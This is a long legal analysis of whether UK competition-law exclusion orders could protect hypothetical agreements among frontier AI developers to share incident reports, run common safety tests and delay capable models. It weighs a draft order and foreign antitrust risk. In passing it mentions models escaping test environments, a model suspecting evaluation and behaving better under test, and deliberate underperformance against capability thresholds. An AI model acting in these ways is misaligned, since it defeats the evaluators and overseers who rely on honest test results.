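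K&L Gates argued in October 2021 that regularly suspending competition law would create considerable uncertainty for businesses and could weaken respect for the law. Like Simmons & Simmons, the firm preferred changing the law for long-term goals such as cutting carbon emissions. Two days later, the minister signed the football order, which did not address a shortage.

The firm's warning was reasonable at the time. Ministers had made four orders between 2006 and 2012, then nine in the two years from March 2020. But they appear to have made none since February 2022, so the power has not become a routine way to manage the economy. The argument for changing the law instead is also less convincing for defence, where an open-ended order can support a long-term policy without loosening the rules for other industries.

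## Whether an AI safety agreement could qualify

The three agreements below are hypothetical examples for testing whether an exclusion order could work for AI. In each, three frontier AI developers with customers in the United Kingdom agree to cooperate.

- Under the incident agreement, each developer tells the others within three days if one of its models behaves dangerously, for example by breaking out of a test environment.
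- Under the testing agreement, the developers run the same safety tests on every new frontier model and promise not to release one that fails.
- Under the pacing agreement, the developers delay any model that can complete at least half of a fixed set of AI research tasks without human help. They wait 90 days after training before releasing the model or using it to build other models. They exchange training schedules so that they can check on each other, and the agreement lasts until all three think that safety methods have caught up.

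### Sharing reports of dangerous behaviour

An agreement to share information about safety incidents probably does not need an exclusion order. A rival would learn very little about prices or launch plans from a description of how a model escaped from a test environment. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and did so without an exclusion order.

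The legal risk comes from the other information in the report. A developer that writes "we have paused the launch while we fix this" has told its rivals about its timetable. Sending the reports through an intermediary would not remove this risk. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), which deals largely with pricing algorithms, points out that exchanging information through a third party can also be illegal.

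Some safety information is commercially sensitive by its nature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed requiring developers to report incidents in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A report that a model can now do much of a research team's work would be a useful warning, but it would also show rivals how far ahead its developer is. An exclusion order might be worth having for this kind of report, though perhaps not for others.

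The reason for an agreement to share reports of faults in AI models would be hard to call exceptional, since airlines and hospitals routinely share reports of near misses. It is easier to call the reason compelling, because a fault in one model may exist in others and could harm people outside the industry. An order could also describe the agreement fairly precisely by listing the types of behaviour to report and what each report may contain. But the order would mainly reassure the companies, and guidance from the CMA could provide much of that reassurance without excluding the agreement from competition law.

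### Applying common tests before release

Under the CMA's 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors, a shared standard does not normally restrict competition if anyone can help to write it, the process is open, everyone can use it on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. The three developers could therefore agree on a set of tests and publish it without an exclusion. Their promise to hold back a model that fails is riskier and may need one, because it makes the standard binding and can keep a product off the market.

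The three developers could make separate promises instead of a joint one, much as Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators without a contract. Separate promises are weaker because each company can drop its own, but an order is harder to justify when the companies could make them.

Support for testing is growing inside the British state. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The comparison supports the claim that the reason for testing is compelling, but it somewhat weakens the claim that it is exceptional, because governments have required checks on aircraft and medicines by law for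 decades. AI is unusual in that the British government has chosen not to require such checks.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, confirmed that choice the next day. He rejected a legal requirement for independent testing because he feared that the United Kingdom could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. An order for the testing agreement could still fit his position, because companies could agree to test their own models without anyone having to keep an untested foreign model out of the country.

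An order can easily describe the tests at first by naming a document published on a particular date, but tests go out of date quickly. If the order covered the tests "as revised from time to time", whoever revised them could change the scope of the exclusion, which is close to what the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments objected to in the dairy order. Test results are also becoming harder to trust. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 85 per cent of runs in an AI Security Institute evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than it does for customers.

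### Delaying the most capable models

The pacing agreement almost certainly needs an exclusion, because it limits technical development and the developers' good intentions would not make that lawful.

The developers could try to rely on the section 9 exemption, but they would have to prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Customers would wait 90 days for a better model in return for a lower chance of disaster, a benefit they share with everyone else and which nobody knows how to measure. In 2023 the CMA let companies count benefits to the wider public when they make agreements to fight climate change, but it has not done so for AI safety. If the three developers are the only ones at the frontier, the agreement might also eliminate too much competition to qualify.

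The reason for the delay is easier to call exceptional than the reasons for sharing reports or running tests, because few products have ever been able to do much of the design work on their successors. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI estimated that its use of research agents in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Faisal takes both figures from the Institute's November letter to the prime minister.

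Whether the reason is compelling depends on a longer argument.

### The argument for an order, step by step

A minister who wanted to make an order for the pacing agreement would probably have to argue something like this:

1. Advanced AI puts the public at serious risk.
2. Competition between developers increases the risk.
3. No developer can slow down enough by itself.
4. A joint delay would reduce the risk.
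5. Nothing less restrictive would be enough.

Paragraph 7 does not require the minister to prove each step. But a court reviewing the order would want to know why the minister was satisfied, and if any step fails, it is hard to see why the reason for restricting competition is compelling.

The best evidence that the risk is serious comes from the government's own experts. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell, the Institute's directors, warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Faisal reports that they wrote there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham repeated their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, according to The Straits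 Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The directors added that they "remain highly uncertain". Ministers have accepted uncertain forecasts before, but those were about familiar events such as food shortages and shipyard closures, and there is no track record from which to estimate the chance of losing control of AI. Many of the estimates come from people in the industry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could threaten human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A minister would be wise to rely on the Institute instead of a company that wants the order. Even so, this is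 probably the easiest step to defend, because a small chance of a very large disaster can be a strong reason to act.

Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and make the dangers of AI more acute. Some opponents of an exemption share his view of the incentives. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the major developers had already shown that they had no incentive to make AI safe, and wanted the government to set rules in advance.

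But competition can also make AI safer. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most careful, and Altman's quick promise about evaluators looks like an example of it. If developers agree on a common minimum, they have less reason to exceed it. Competition seems to make developers faster without making them careless about everything. An order could therefore let them agree on how long to wait but leave them to compete on how thoroughly they test.

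Anthropic's actions in November seem inconsistent with the claim that no developer can slow down by itself. It announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

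A few hours of share trading are weak evidence about whether customers will leave, and a company near the front of the race can probably withstand a delay better than one that is behind. The 14 days are also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. So the evidence fits a narrower claim, that no developer can withstand a long delay by itself, and the order would need to cover only long delays.

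There are two reasons to think a joint delay would reduce the risk. Outside testers would have three months with a model before its public release, and the developer could use that time to fix what they found. The pacing agreement also covers internal use, so it would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a developer produces a new model every six months and relies on each one to do the research for its successor. A 90-day wait could stretch the cycle to about nine months, so four generations would take three years instead of two. The real effect would be smaller, because the developer's staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

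Some critics think delays on this scale are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver needs to stop. He would probably make the same objection to a 90-day wait, even though it is more than six times as long. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, three months may not be enough to find out. The invented agreement also does not require the developers to do safety work while they wait, so they could spend the time preparing a larger training run.

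The weakest step is the claim that nothing less restrictive would be enough, because the obvious alternative to a long joint delay is a statute. Parliament could make every developer wait, including those that would never sign an agreement, without the companies having to discuss their plans with each other. Amodei himself proposed in June that governments should require qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain level of computing power, and should be able to block dangerous ones. The oliritchie blog post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the government should now keep Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules.

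Ministers could reply that they need something sooner. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the leaders' summit that November. But the lack of a British law is at least partly the government's own choice. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said "We will legislate wherever necessary", and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. A minister would struggle to argue that legislation would fail when the government has not tried it. An order would be easier to defend as a stopgap that let developers start waiting while Parliament considered a bill.

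### Triggers, costs and outsiders

Even if a minister accepted the whole argument, the pacing agreement would still raise several practical difficulties.

Developers have not agreed on what should trigger a delay. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. But AI's share of Anthropic's research grew from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and it would be hard to pick the day on which models "began" to do this. An order needs a trigger that a company's lawyers can recognise, and each of the likely ones has problems:

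| Possible trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers know it in advance and outsiders can check it fairly easily | A more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the limit |
| Score on a fixed set of tasks | Measures what the model can do | Developers could aim just below the limit, or the model could underperform |
| Share of research done by AI | Closest to the danger that worries the Institute | Companies measure it themselves and may count differently |

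It is even harder to say when a delay is no longer necessary. Ministers could end the groceries exclusion once supplies had recovered. With AI, the Institute's directors see no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe, and there is no agreed standard for such evidence. An agreement that lasts until safety techniques are good enough might therefore continue indefinitely, or end as soon as one developer wants to launch a new system. A fixed end date is crude, but everyone would know in advance when the agreement would end.

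A delay would also deprive the public of benefits. Unlike the surplus milk that farmers would have thrown away in 2020, a finished AI model is valuable as soon as its training ends. Huamani reports that the subscribers suing in California object to paying for products that improve more slowly, but the harm could go well beyond subscriptions. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. Reynolds worries that limits on the pace of development could leave the United Kingdom without the tools it needs to deal with AI's security risks.

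The harm from the agreement grows with every model the developers delay, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that might never have happened. Ministers would therefore struggle to show afterwards that the exclusion order had been worth making.

The leading developers might gain at the public's expense, as critics of the American waiver warned. They could earn money from their existing models for another 90 days without worrying about being overtaken by one another. Smaller developers could use the time to catch up, but some buy computing power from the leading companies or rely on their investment. If the parties agreed to withhold chips or money from developers that refused to join, they could remove competitors and call it a safety measure. An order should not protect such agreements.

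Developers that do not join the agreement could carry on as before. Narayan said that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the United Kingdom needs the support of the United States and China to secure global safeguards, and an exclusion order cannot bring in either country.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If the closest one is a year behind, a 90-day wait uses up about a quarter of the parties' lead, and they keep most of the benefit. If it is two months behind, the public will get an equally capable model a month before the wait ends, from a company that may have taken fewer precautions. The parties would probably insist on a clause that let them stop waiting once an outsider caught up. Such a clause is reasonable, but it would let any outsider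 that caught up, however careless, end the delay for all the parties.

### An illustrative order

The draft below was written for this reference, in plain language instead of legal wording. Most of its features come from *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* and the 2012 fuel order. It covers all three invented agreements.

1. A company based anywhere in the world can take part if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and supplies that model to customers in the United Kingdom. The existing parties cannot turn away a company that qualifies.
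2. The Chapter I prohibition does not apply when these companies agree to carry out a qualifying activity. They may share reports of dangerous model behaviour, and they may run the safety tests listed in the order and hold back models that fail. They may also wait up to 90 days after training before releasing a model above the capability limit or using it to improve other models.
3. A model is above the limit if the AI Security Institute finds that it can complete at least half of the research tasks listed in the order without human help. Only a new order can change the list of tasks or tests.
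4. The agreement must be intended to reduce the danger of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, or automated research that makes these dangers worse. It must not restrict competition in any other way or affect the supply of chips, computing power, data or investment to anyone else.
5. The companies may not share information about prices, costs, customers, launch plans or training schedules, either directly or through the Institute. They may tell each other only that a waiting period has begun and when it will end.
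6. The Secretary of State must be a party to any agreement on waiting periods. An Institute official must attend every meeting and send the minutes to the CMA. The order protects only companies that give the Institute access to each new frontier model as soon as its training ends.
7. The companies must notify the Secretary of State of each agreement within 14 days, with the names of the parties, the date and a description. They must report each waiting period on the day it starts.
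8. The Secretary of State must publish a register of agreements and waiting periods within seven days of each notification. The register can leave out technical details that would help an attacker.
9. After six months the Secretary of State must publish a review, with separate assessments from the Institute and the CMA. The order expires after one year.
10. The order has no retrospective clause and leaves the Chapter II prohibition in force.

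The figure of 10²⁶ calculations comes from California's 2025 law on frontier AI. It determines only who may take part, so it matters little that computing power is a poor measure of danger.

The Secretary of State has to join any agreement on waiting periods so that the government has a veto without needing a separate power to turn the exclusion on and off. The fuel order works in much the same way. A minister who thought a proposed delay was a cover for raising prices could refuse to sign.

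The supervision rules are meant to make up for the Institute's lack of legal power to demand a model. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute had been given early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September, according to AJ Bell, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. An exclusion order cannot force a company to hand over a model, but its protection can be limited to companies that do.

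It is less certain that the Institute could cope with the work. It would have to test each new model, attend the meetings and keep commercial secrets from passing between the companies. Narayan put its technical staff at over a hundred, and it receives £80 million a year, while Metreweli estimated worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. The government would probably have to give the Institute more money, or charge the companies for supervision under separate legislation.

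The Institute would at least be separate from the department that makes the order. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the Institute to a new AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Competition policy stayed with the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A business secretary who wanted companies to launch products sooner would therefore not be in charge of the officials who test those products.

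The draft leaves out a retrospective clause because the developers have no good reason to start before an order is made. Supermarkets had to respond to empty shelves within days in 2020, but the AI developers can wait a few weeks for an order, and the government can sign one overnight if necessary. Outsiders also do not know exactly what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed before OpenAI disclosed their joint work, and a minister should not declare those conversations lawful without seeing a record of them. The case for omitting the clause would be weaker if the government had asked the companies to start talking, as it did with carbon dioxide in 2021. The clause could then cover agreements made after the request.

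### The pacing agreement under the draft order

The invented pacing agreement would need some changes before the draft order could protect it:

| Term of the agreement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers take part | Passes | They qualify, as long as they let other qualifying companies join and the Secretary of State signs too |
| They wait 90 days before release or internal use | Passes | The delay is a qualifying activity and is within the limit |
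| The wait applies to models that can do half of the research tasks | Depends on the Institute | Its officials have to run the test and decide whether the model passed the limit |
| The developers exchange training schedules | Fails | Schedules are barred information, so the Institute has to check compliance instead |
| The agreement lasts until safety methods have caught up | Fails after a year | The exclusion expires, and any later delay needs a new order |
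| The purpose is to make AI safer | Probably passes | The minutes and other records would help to show whether the developers meant it |

The term about schedules is the easiest to remove, but even without it the developers would learn something about each other's plans. Suppose one developer finishes training a model on 1 March, and the Institute finds that the model is above the limit, so the developer cannot release it before 30 May. A second developer finishes its model on 20 April and has to wait until 19 July. The second developer knows almost exactly when its rival can launch and that it will have the weaker product for about seven weeks. It might cut its prices for that period, which would be good for customers, or it might save its advertising budget until July.

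Under any pacing agreement, each company learns something about when its rivals will launch, because it knows they are waiting. The public register would at least give customers and smaller developers the same dates.

The start date may cause more arguments than the capability limit. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training, so a company could say that training ended in January and that its work in February was only a minor update. The Institute would need access to the training records to judge such a claim. It would also have to watch for models that score just under 50 per cent on the research tasks, whether by chance or because the developer aimed for that score.

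If an exclusion covered the agreement and one developer broke its promise, the others could ask a British court to enforce the wait, which they could not do under a void agreement. Enforcement matters because a developer is most likely to break the agreement when it has an especially good model. A court might still be reluctant to stop a company from releasing a product because of a disputed test, and no British order can end the lawsuit in California.

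It is harder to predict whether the minister would make the order. A minister who wanted to make it could point to the Institute's letter, the speed at which AI is taking over research, and earlier orders that addressed distant or uncertain harms. The feared harm would fall mostly on people outside the agreement and might be impossible to reverse. These are respectable reasons for calling the case exceptional and compelling, although no previous order has been based on the danger of the companies' own products.

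In December 2026 the minister would probably be Reynolds, who opposes British legislation to restrict the pace of development. The order would not force anyone to slow down, so he could sign it without contradicting himself. But it could keep British customers waiting up to 90 days for the best models, which is a milder version of the outcome he wants to avoid. If he refused, a court would be very unlikely to make him change his decision. If he signed, a customer or a rival developer could ask a court to review the order, and the government would probably find it hardest to explain why it had allowed companies to agree on a delay that it was unwilling to put to Parliament.

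## Legal risks an exclusion order would leave in place

A valid exclusion order would protect AI developers from the Chapter I prohibition as long as they kept to its terms, but they would still be subject to several other British rules and to competition law abroad. A court could also strike the order down.

### What an order does to enforcement and damages claims

The CMA can fine companies over an agreement, or direct them to end it, only if the agreement breaks competition law. Customers and rivals who sue for damages must also show a breach. If an order lifts the Chapter I prohibition for an agreement, neither the CMA nor claimants can rely on a Chapter I breach.

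The CMA could still investigate, since it would need only reasonable grounds to suspect that the developers had gone further than the order allowed. The developers would then have to produce their records, and would probably have to prove that they had met the order's conditions.

The CMA also has powers that do not depend on either prohibition, and paragraph 7 does not let ministers suspend them. Under the Enterprise Act 2002 it can investigate a whole market and impose remedies even if nobody has broken the law. Under a 2024 Act it can set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital companies. It brought Google's search business under that regime in October 2025, but left out the Gemini assistant at that stage.

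A retrospective clause can defeat claims about past conduct, but only back to the date it sets. Suppose three developers agreed on a pace limit in August 2026, and an order came into force on 1 March 2027 with a clause reaching back to 1 January 2027. If the clause followed the groceries order, it would cover only agreements made since that date, so the August agreement would stay outside the order, even after March, until the developers made it again. A customer in England generally has six years to sue, and that period does not start until the breach has ended and the customer could reasonably have known about it. Coordination in autumn 2026 could therefore lead to a claim in the 2030s.

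If a customer had already sued over an agreement that the order's retrospective clause covered, the claim would lose its legal basis. The customer might then challenge the clause under human rights law. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium had violated shipowners' property rights by passing a law that retrospectively wiped out their negligence claims. British courts can refuse to apply secondary legislation, such as an exclusion order, if it breaches the same rights. The government's best reply would be that the *Competition Act 1998* expressly allows retrospective clauses.

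### How developers could lose their protection

The draft order in the previous section bars developers from sharing training schedules. If an engineer at a meeting about safety tests mentions that her company's next training run will finish in April, the order does not protect that disclosure. In 2009 the European Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, and that courts may presume a company that stays in the market uses what it has learned from a rival. Companies that only listened are therefore also at risk, unless they object openly or report what happened.

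As with the supermarkets in the pasta example, it is unclear whether the slip would also remove the developers' protection for the 90-day wait. If the developers regularly exchanged schedules as part of the pacing agreement, a court could decide that the whole agreement fell outside the order. As with the dairy processors, separate agreements for incident reports, tests and waiting periods would limit how much protection the developers could lose.

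Under the CMA's leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape a fine, so each developer would have a reason to report a serious breach before its rivals did.

An order's expiry could also leave a company that followed the rules exposed to legal risk. If the order ended on 28 February 2028 and a developer finished training a model on 8 February, its 90-day wait would run until 8 May. The order would cover the first 20 days, but for the other 70 the developer would be keeping a promise to its rivals without legal protection. It could decide by itself to keep waiting, but it would need evidence that it had made that decision independently. To avoid this, a pacing order would need to let developers complete any wait they had already begun.

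### Abuse of dominance and the cartel offence

An order limited to Chapter I leaves dominant companies open to claims under Chapter II. There are at least three developers at the frontier, so perhaps none is dominant alone. But companies can be collectively dominant if they are linked closely enough to act as one in the market, and an agreement about when to release models could be such a link.

Exemption from the Chapter I prohibition does not protect companies from Chapter II, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. A European shipping case illustrates this. Several shipping lines on routes between northern Europe and Zaire belonged to a liner conference, a kind of association that European law exempted from its equivalent of Chapter I. They timed cut-price sailings to coincide with their main independent competitor's sailings and shared the lost revenue. In 2000 the European Court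 of Justice upheld the finding that they had abused a collective dominant position, despite the exemption.

Developers that used their joint wait to squeeze a smaller rival would be in a similar position. Whether the wait itself could be an abuse is less clear. Chapter II covers limits on technical development, but a dominant company can argue that it had an objective justification, such as safety. In 1991 the toolmaker Hilti argued that other companies' nails were dangerous in its nail guns. The EU's lower court replied that Britain had laws and public authorities to deal with dangerous products, so a dominant company should not act against them on its own initiative. AI developers would have a better case, because they would be holding back their own products under a minister's order. A court would probably hesitate to find that delay abusive, but the Act doesn't rule out such a finding.

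Damages for abuse of dominance could be large. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that Apple had abused its dominance over the distribution of iPhone apps, in a case worth up to £1.5 billion. The claimant represented millions of British users, who did not have to sign up. To remove this risk for AI developers, a minister could exclude only the waiting period from Chapter II, which would still apply to everything else the developers did.

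The criminal cartel offence in the Enterprise Act 2002 might also apply, because an exclusion order lifts only prohibitions in the Competition Act. Individuals can commit the offence by agreeing that competing businesses will limit supply or production, and since 2014 prosecutors have not had to prove dishonesty. An agreement to withhold a model from British customers for 90 days seems to fit that description. A prosecution would be very unlikely while the companies kept to a public order, and staff would have a defence if they had not meant to hide the arrangement from customers and the CMA, or had taken reasonable steps to get legal advice first. The companies could also avoid the offence by publishing the details in the London Gazette, the government's official journal, before carrying out the agreement.

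### Why British permission would not bind an American court

The most serious risk is in the United States, where most leading developers are based. *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* is the leading case on whether a foreign government's permission protects companies from American antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court (1993) decided it by five votes to four, and the permission at issue was Britain's.

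Nineteen American states accused insurance companies, including a group of London reinsurers, of conspiring to restrict the cover available to American businesses. Reinsurers insure other insurers, so an insurer may be unable to offer a policy that they refuse to back. The London companies allegedly agreed to limit cover for pollution in North America, making it "almost entirely unavailable" to most buyers in California. The companies replied that Parliament had set up a comprehensive system for regulating their market and that their conduct was consistent with British law and policy. The British government supported them in court.

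The majority held that the Sherman Act applies to conduct abroad that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. The reinsurers asked the court to decline the claims out of comity, the respect that countries' legal systems show each other. The majority saw no "true conflict" with British law, because Britain did not require the reinsurers to do what the Sherman Act banned. They could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making the agreement. The court let the states' claims go ahead without deciding whether the reinsurers were liable.

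The four dissenters would have dismissed the claims against the reinsurers because they were British companies that had acted mainly in Britain, and the British government had a "heavy" interest in regulating them, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. Even that reasoning would give little protection to Anthropic or OpenAI, American companies that do much of their work in California.

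An exclusion order would be more specific than the permission in *Hartford Fire*, since a minister would have approved a particular kind of agreement. That would not change the result, because the majority wrote that American law can apply even if the foreign state has a strong policy of encouraging the conduct. The developers would have to defend their agreement under American law, though they might persuade an American court that it was reasonable.

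Companies may have a defence, however, when a foreign government compels the conduct. In its 2017 guidelines on international enforcement, written with the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. Department of Justice accepts this defence, known as foreign sovereign compulsion, on three conditions. The government must have ordered the conduct under threat of severe penalties, it must have acted as a government and not as a trader, and the companies must be able to comply entirely within its territory.

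The guidelines give an example that is close to a pacing agreement. Three governments urge their producers to cut output of a commodity that has flooded the market. One government orders the cuts, with substantial penalties for companies that refuse, while producers in the other two countries voluntarily agree to make similar cuts. Only the producers who were ordered to cut output have a defence.

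An exclusion order would allow AI developers to cooperate but not require them to, so their cooperation would count as voluntary. An Act of Parliament that ordered a delay would give them a better defence under US antitrust law, but only for what they did in Britain. The US agencies would not accept that defence for a training run or a postponed launch in California.

Compulsion can also be hard to establish. American buyers of vitamin C sued four Chinese exporters in 2005 for fixing prices and restricting supply. A jury found against the two companies that had not settled. In 2021, 16 years after the buyers sued, an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because it read Chinese regulations as having required the exporters to collude, according to Justia's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021). The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that the court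 misread *Hartford Fire*, since nobody had shown that the companies faced severe sanctions or had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

The Secretary of State's signature on the agreement, which the draft order requires, would not protect the companies in American courts either. A foreign government can often claim immunity from those courts, but the companies that deal with it cannot share it. A separate rule stops American judges from declaring a foreign government's official acts invalid, but a judge could find that the companies had broken the Sherman Act without questioning the validity of the British order.

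An order might have some influence on American officials. The U.S. Department of Justice considers other countries' stated policies when it decides whether to bring a case. It also does not treat genuine lobbying of a foreign government as an antitrust violation, so the developers could ask British ministers for an order with little risk of action by the U.S. agencies. But American officials' views on AI coordination vary. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, giving his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both exemptions and new regulation. Another senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

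Private claimants can sue regardless of British policy, and the subscribers in Buist v. Anthropic already have. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 offers a little protection against American damages. It bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for treble damages, and it lets some defendants sue in Britain to recover whatever they paid above the claimant's actual loss. Companies whose principal place of business is in the United States can't use this right to recover damages, so it might help a British company such as Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

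### The European Union

A British minister cannot lift the EU's equivalent of the Chapter I prohibition, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European rule on government involvement resembles the American one. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, Article 101 does not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition. Companies remain liable if public authorities only encourage them to cooperate, even to achieve a public policy goal through self-regulation.

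A French case tested this rule after the BSE crisis of 2000 and 2001, when demand for beef collapsed. Federations of farmers and slaughterhouses agreed on minimum prices and a temporary stop to imports, with encouragement from the French agriculture minister. The Commission fined the federations. In 2006 an EU court reduced the fines but held that the minister's encouragement did not make the agreement lawful.

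Permission from a government outside the EU has not protected companies from EU competition law either. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American producers accused of fixing prices in Europe relied on an American statute that exempted export cartels from antitrust law. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument because the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them. British companies lost the same argument in the United States in 1993.

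*Wood Pulp* also established that European law covers an agreement that companies make elsewhere but implement in the EU, for example by selling there at the agreed price. It is debatable whether companies "implement" an agreement in the EU by not selling something there. But in a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the court confirmed that European law also applies if conduct abroad will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, even if the agreement isn't implemented there.

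### A pacing agreement in three countries

Suppose three developers sign a pacing agreement covered by a UK order. They train their models in California and sell them worldwide, so customers in Manchester, Lyon and San Francisco all wait 90 days for a new model.

| Customer in | Law on the agreement | Does the UK order help? | Who could take action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | Chapter I prohibition | Yes, if the developers kept to its terms | Nobody under Chapter I, but Chapter II still applies |
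| Lyon | Article 101 | No | The European Commission, the French competition authority and customers |
| San Francisco | Sherman Act | No | American antitrust agencies, states and subscribers |

The claim in San Francisco is simpler than the one in *Hartford Fire*. American companies would be carrying out the agreement in the United States, so the court would not have to decide how far the Sherman Act reaches abroad.

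The customer in Lyon could rely on the test from the Intel case. The developers would know that French customers had to wait, and the effect would be immediate and probably substantial if the three companies sold the most capable models. But the customer would normally have to sue in Europe. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that people cannot recover damages under American antitrust law for a separate loss they suffer abroad, even if the same agreement also harmed Americans.

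The developers could largely avoid both foreign laws by delaying the release of their models only in the United Kingdom, but they would lose most of the safety benefit because the models would already be available everywhere else. The wait before using a model to build its successor would have to apply in California, where the order cannot protect the developers.

### Challenging the order in a British court

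A rival developer or a customer could ask the High Court for judicial review of the order, normally within three months. The court would consider whether the minister had acted within the power that Parliament granted, not whether the order was a good idea.

The word "satisfied" in paragraph 7 gives the minister wide but not unlimited discretion. In the leading case on the word, from 1976, the education secretary had declared himself satisfied that Tameside council was acting unreasonably by keeping its grammar schools, and had ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensives. The House of Lords held that he had no proper basis for that view. Courts have since used the case to check whether a minister asked the right question and took reasonable steps to find the relevant facts. A minister who relied only on the AI companies' own account of the danger would be vulnerable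 to challenge, and would be much safer after consulting the AI Security Institute and the CMA and considering less restrictive options.

The minister must also use the power for a proper purpose. In 1968, in a case dairy farmers brought over milk prices, the House of Lords held that ministers must use their discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that grants it. If documents showed that a minister had justified an order on safety grounds but really made it to persuade a developer to build data centres in Britain, a court could quash the order. The draft order's condition that developers give the Institute access to their models should carry less legal risk, since officials need that access to supervise the agreement.

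A challenger could also argue that the minister had handed part of the decision to the Institute. Under the draft order, the Institute decides whether a model is above the capability limit, and so whether the developers may delay it together. The government could answer that the order itself sets the tasks and the pass mark, and that the Institute only scores the results.

Irrationality is harder to prove, because the claimant must show that no reasonable minister could have made the order. Courts are especially reluctant to replace a minister's forecast with their own when national security or a possible crisis is involved.

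No exclusion order appears to have been challenged in court. Several expired within months, which left little reason to sue, and the companies best able to pay for a case were often the ones that benefited from the orders. The closest comparison is probably the challenge to Lloyds TSB's takeover of the bank HBOS during the financial crisis. In October 2008 the business secretary, Peter Mandelson, cleared the merger to protect financial stability, although the Office of Fair Trading had warned that it could harm competition. A group of Scottish objectors argued that the government had made up its mind in advance. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected their case that December, about six weeks after the decision. HBOS's losses then helped push the merged bank into a government rescue, so the tribunal's ruling did not mean the decision was a good one.

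If a challenge succeeded, the court would normally treat the order as if it had never been valid. Developers that had relied on it for months could then face fines and damages claims for the whole period. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have been able to limit this harm by quashing a measure only for the future. In deciding whether to do so, they must consider the interests of people who relied on the measure and of those who would gain from quashing it, who here would include customers hoping to claim damages.
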